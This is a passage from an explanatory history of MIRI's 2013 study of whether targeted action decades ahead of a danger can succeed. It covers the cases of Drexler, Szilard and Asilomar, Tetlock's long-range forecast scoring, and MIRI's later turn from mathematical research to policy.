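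Drexler is the most regrettable omission. Muehlhauser had sketched the case to Sinick from memory on 22 June. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* mentioned a scenario in which self-copying machines consume everything, which caught the public's attention. Researchers working on harmless materials then found it harder to get money, and they kept Drexler from having much influence over the US government's nanotechnology programme. If this account is accurate, Drexler tried to guide a new technology decades ahead and lost influence over it partly because he had described its dangers. His case would then be among the closest to MIRI's own position and to the kind of backfire Muehlhauser worried about.

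### Warnings that people heed

One reader of the MIRI summary objected that a successful warning can look like a false prediction, which affects how anyone should score such cases. Suppose ten people warn of ten real dangers, governments act on five of the warnings in time, and the other five disasters happen. A researcher who later checks the forecasts will mark five of them wrong, even though only those five helped prevent a disaster.

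The objection can also excuse wrong predictions, because anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say that people listened. To tell a prevented disaster from a wrong prediction, a researcher has to find out who acted because of the warning and whether they did enough to change the outcome. This is fairly easy for Arrhenius and Wiener, since hardly anyone acted on what they wrote. It is harder for *The Limits to Growth*. The reader pointed out that it and *The Population Bomb* were extremely influential, so they may have helped to prevent what they described.

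Muehlhauser had asked in his first email whether anyone had carried out policies based on the book and what effects those policies had. Sinick promised on 7 July to spend a little time on this, but their correspondence contains no answer. MIRI therefore judged the book's accuracy without knowing its influence, although the whole project was about influence on later events.

### The companion study of policy-makers

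On 12 September MIRI published a second set of findings from the same method. Sinick had looked at how governments dealt with past dangers, to learn how well they might deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) improves on the planning study by stating what makes a case relevant. Muehlhauser and Sinick chose six features. The danger arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, a good outcome requires difficult global coordination, preparation takes much careful work, policy-makers have strong personal reasons to succeed, and the stakes are global.

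Most of the cases matched poorly. Climate change was expected to harm mainly poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had less at stake themselves. Smallpox was an ancient and familiar disease. Solar storms that damage power grids and satellites might cost up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

Of the undecided cases, the financial crisis came closest to supporting a conclusion. Sinick relied on one book about it, by a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The crisis hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it, and senior officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warning about excessive borrowing. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI risk. The response to chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was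 a possible counterexample because it may have been surprisingly swift, but he had read only the first 100 pages of a book about it.

MIRI again drew no confident conclusion. This list has a selection effect too, since it would probably have omitted a crash that regulators quietly averted. A reader on Less Wrong thought MIRI had missed the best comparison, the invention of nuclear weapons, which also came from new science, could be done in secret and gave a large advantage to whoever finished first. Muehlhauser later continued the project informally by collecting relevant passages from audiobooks, without analysing them.

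### The February 2014 review

When Muehlhauser reviewed the year's strategic research in February 2014, he wrote that it was difficult to find strong tests of MIRI's assumptions that needed few resources. He said both historical studies had taken "only small steps" towards good tests. He concluded that long-range forecasting was hard, but that the stakes were high enough to call for trying harder and involving more researchers. He thought MIRI had to be prepared for a 2:1 update on one strategically important question to take ten PhD theses' worth of work.

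Evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false gives a 2:1 update, which doubles the odds that the claim is true. Someone who thought the claim 50 per cent likely (odds of 1:1) moves to 2:1, or 67 per cent. Someone who began at 10 per cent (1:9) moves to 2:9, or about 18 per cent. Going from 50 per cent to 97 per cent takes five such updates, or fifty theses at Muehlhauser's rate of ten per update.

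He had not measured the figure, but offered it as something MIRI might have to accept. The 2013 study was small by comparison. If a thesis takes four years, ten of them take 40 years of one person's work, while MIRI's in-depth posts took at most about 60 hours each. If strategic evidence takes anywhere near as much work as ten theses, a summer of part-time case research could hardly have given MIRI grounds to reverse its decision to put mathematics first, whatever Sinick had found.

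Muehlhauser changed how MIRI studied strategy, based on lessons from the whole year's work, not just this study. MIRI would stop running large strategic projects itself. It would write up ideas that it and its collaborators at Oxford had already worked out but never explained, and choose topics by asking intelligent critics what they found unconvincing. It would publish at least four interviews with experts a month, up from fewer than three in late 2013, because each took only a few hours of staff time. It also planned to publish short descriptions of open questions for graduate students, who had been asking which projects would help.

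## Later attempts at the same question, 2015 to 2026

Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, returned to two of the 2013 cases, Leo Szilard's patent and the Asilomar conference. She read primary and secondary sources and interviewed people who knew the events. MIRI published her two reports, each about 70 pages long, in 2015. To decide what would make a past case a useful comparison, she asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell why work on AI risk looked unpromising to him. She then chose six features, including a lack of feedback and a start at least fifteen years before the expected danger. A past effort that had these features and still succeeded would be a reason for hope about AI.

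### Szilard's patent and his campaign for secrecy

In 2013 Sinick accepted that Szilard had kept his chain-reaction patent from the Nazis, but thought the foresight behind it was obvious. It was not obvious to Szilard's colleagues, since he filed the patent more than four years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. According to Physics Today (1976), leading British physicists thought his proposed chain reaction entirely unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time, but Szilard had foreseen that a chain reaction was possible before he knew how to produce one.

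The patent has two dates because Szilard filed it in 1934 and secured its secrecy in 1936. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace led, quotes the relevant passages of her report in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Szilard's amendments in June and July 1934 described the critical mass and the potential for explosives. Patents normally make an invention public, so he asked the British War Office to keep this one secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty agreed in February 1936, after Szilard warned it of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

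Grace found it unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the technology or interest the military in it. He failed either way, according to the summary of her conclusions in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The Admiralty agreed to keep one document secret, but that could not stop physicists elsewhere from making the same discoveries.

Szilard's later efforts had more effect. After the discovery of fission in late 1938, he and his allies persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results. This largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and several powers then began weapons programmes. Grace judged that Szilard had probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because that project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein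 also warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. Roosevelt's government set up a committee on uranium, but it does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Szilard filed the patent eleven years before the first bomb and began the secrecy campaign about six years before it. The patent had no lasting effect, but the secrecy campaign probably had some. One reason may be that by 1939 he knew which results to hide, because the discovery of fission had shown how a chain reaction could work. This modestly supports proposition P, the claim that targeted action on a distant event is very hard, even for someone who foresees it correctly.

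### What the Asilomar scientists foresaw

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg put off the next step, inserting the new DNA into living bacteria, after another scientist objected. A year later, new methods made such experiments much easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of them, and everyone complied. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, ended the halt in February 1975 and recommended safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of its funding.

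In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found little long-range foresight in these events. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that participants had spent little time on dangers five or more years away. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods. The organisers deliberately excluded germ warfare and the genetic engineering of humans.

The dangers the participants did discuss turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace points out that this does not prove they were wrong to be cautious, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions.

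The conference made laboratories safer. Scientists from other fields had rushed into the work without training in how to handle microbes, and the new rules forced them to learn. Companies followed the rules too, although nobody required them to. But Grace could not tell whether the same rules would have prevented a real disaster. She imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

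The scientists acted partly out of concern for the public, but many also wanted to avoid outside regulation, and a law professor frightened them on the last night with a talk on their legal liability if anyone was harmed. Berg told Grace that the openness of the process had earned scientists a lot of public trust. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, a critical essay for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that scientists' self-government has led to distrust in the long run.

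| Feature that makes AI work look unpromising | Szilard's patent | Asilomar conference |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is new | Yes | Partly, since natural microbes posed similar dangers |
| Few eminent scientists are concerned | Yes, for at least five years | No, eminent scientists led the response |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The response helps only against this danger | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
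| There is little feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Action begins 15 or more years ahead | Perhaps in Szilard's own estimate, but 11 years in fact | No |

Asilomar is nearly irrelevant to proposition P because, as the last row shows, the scientists were responding to experiments they could already do. Their success or failure therefore shows little about acting decades ahead.

AI Impacts also used Grace's six features to search more systematically for similar attempts. It reasoned that successes with all six might be rare either because few people make such attempts or because the attempts usually fail. Only the second would justify pessimism about AI safety work. The search found four reasonably close examples, all concerning nuclear weapons: three of Szilard's own efforts and a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. AI Impacts had not yet assessed how well they worked, and four attempts to deal with one danger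 could not settle how often such efforts succeed.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser had meanwhile moved to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), he wrote that he had begun to investigate the record of long-range forecasting and planning, the two halves of the 2013 question. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) dealt only with forecasting.

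Grace's two cases show that accurate forecasts and successful plans do not always go together. Szilard was right about the bomb, but his patent achieved nothing, while the Asilomar scientists made laboratories safer even though the danger they feared hardly existed. If nobody could forecast anything decades ahead, proposition P would be very plausible, because people would not know what to aim at. Accurate forecasts would not refute it, since people can foresee an event and still be unable to change it.

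Muehlhauser's main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000 could mean a single universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. For a 1967 prediction that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, the evaluators found two sources. Their figures differed substantially, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over.

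Even forecasts that clearly came true may show little skill. If half of someone's predictions are correct, the forecaster was well calibrated if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but overconfident if they gave each 90 per cent. Most exercises recorded no probabilities. Forecasters can also do well by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. To measure difficulty, researchers need to know how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions, but they can seldom make that comparison.

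Forecasters often had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts. It is also hard to say why one method does better than another unless the researchers assigned forecasters to methods at random, because the people using the better method might have known more about the subject.

The last obstacle was that even a very good study might not apply to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project avoided most of the other problems by asking carefully worded questions, such as whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within 25 years. Open Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, wrote their forecasts quickly while preparing grants, and often had no clear past frequency to start from.

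Muehlhauser also commissioned a new evaluation of old long-range forecasts, but the evaluation treated every forecast as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen. This produced odd verdicts, and Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

Muehlhauser found some encouragement in the Good Judgment Project, a later series of forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of a yes-or-no question. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer range, but going from one year to several decades is a large extrapolation.

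### Expert forecasts after 25 years

Better evidence became available once the periods covered by Tetlock's oldest forecasts had ended. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups of people to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), first released in 2023. They credited Muehlhauser's prodding, without which they might never have written the paper.

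They chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. In 1988 and 1997, participants judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, and nine of the 34 as experts on borders.

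Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for one forecast is

(f − x)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if not, so lower scores are better. The table gives averages across all three periods. Its last column shows the score for always forecasting the overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

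| Subject | Experts | Other forecasters | Always stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The experts did clearly better than non-experts on nuclear weapons. When the experts gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as the period lengthened.

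Forecasters also had to judge how risk accumulates. If an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in *n* periods is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 36 per cent after ten years and 67 per cent after 25. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10 per cent or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. The experts on nuclear weapons came closest to it.

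The experts' advantage rests on very few events, because India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear change in the data. The statistical test compares 126 combinations of country, survey year and period, but these are not independent, because a country that tests a weapon within five years has also done so within 25. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attributed whatever predictability they found to easy questions "in a placid period of history".

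In 1997 the nuclear experts in the study by Tetlock and colleagues gave an average chance of 11 per cent that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18 per cent. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a war had happened, the experts did worse, because whoever gives an event a lower probability scores worse if it happens. A good record in quiet decades is therefore little reason to trust the same experts when they dismiss an unprecedented catastrophe.

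### What became of MIRI's own plan

None of this research tested MIRI's 2013 decision to put mathematics first. MIRI followed that plan for several years and added a more engineering-based research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the newer programme had largely failed. MIRI began cutting back its technical research, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication.

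In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, which did the theoretical work closest to the 2013 plan. One reader was puzzled because MIRI now wanted a pause in AI development, which the reader thought would be useful only if someone used the time to solve the technical problems. A staff member replied that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in this research to keep supporting it, but that MIRI still sponsored some other technical work.

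That December, MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research, the technical effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and elsewhere. MIRI now thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research. Events in 2023 had also made politics look more promising to MIRI, because the public and policy-makers took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected.

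A year later, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research. This omits its years of outreach before 2013. For 2026 it planned to expand its public campaign and its work on an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. It budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

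The three failures that Muehlhauser listed in 2013 did not include slowness. They all concern what happens to an action after somebody takes it. MIRI's research may also have focused on the wrong kind of system. In 2013 much of it concerned programs that rewrite their own code, but developers now train systems whose inner workings nobody designed, which MIRI summarises as "grown, not crafted".

MIRI's new plan is as targeted as the old one, since an agreement not to build superintelligence is also aimed at one event. MIRI chose a different means and now expects to act much closer to the event, but it did not switch to the broad interventions that Muehlhauser had thought P might favour.

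### How soon MIRI came to expect AI

When Muehlhauser set out the question in 2013, he granted that AI was somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of the century. In 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll on when AI would match people across a wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032.

Most of the answers were under ten years, but one researcher gave 52, and the mean was 14.6. MIRI no longer thought it likely that such AI was 30 or more years away. Its staff had expected AI soon even before 2023, but OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected.

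These answers are what one institute's researchers expected, so they cannot measure how far off the 2013 timescale was. But they show that MIRI had stopped relying on it.

The shorter timescale both helped and hurt MIRI's original plan. A closer event should be easier to foresee and influence, which made P less of an obstacle. But if advanced AI arrives around 2032, the mathematicians will have had about 19 years from 2013 to finish their work, instead of at least 37.

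### Why MIRI's record says little about proposition P

P is a claim about how hard targeted action usually is, and MIRI is one case. Suppose that 2 per cent of research programmes like MIRI's succeed if P is true, and 20 per cent if it is false. A failure is then only about 1.2 times as likely if P is true (98 per cent against 80 per cent), and would raise someone's confidence in P from 50 per cent to 55 per cent. That is much less than the 2:1 update Muehlhauser discussed in February 2014.

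Factors other than distance in time could also explain MIRI's failure. The mathematics may have been too hard for a small team, in which case the team would have failed even if the event had been five years away.

A success would count for more, because on the same assumptions it would be ten times as likely if P were false as if P were true. Someone might argue that MIRI partly succeeded, because its early work helped create the field of AI safety and the public concern about AI in the 2020s. To use this against P, they would have to estimate how much of that would have happened without MIRI, and show that it came from targeted research rather than the institute's years of general outreach. They would also have to show that it made the arrival of advanced AI go better, which nobody can yet observe.
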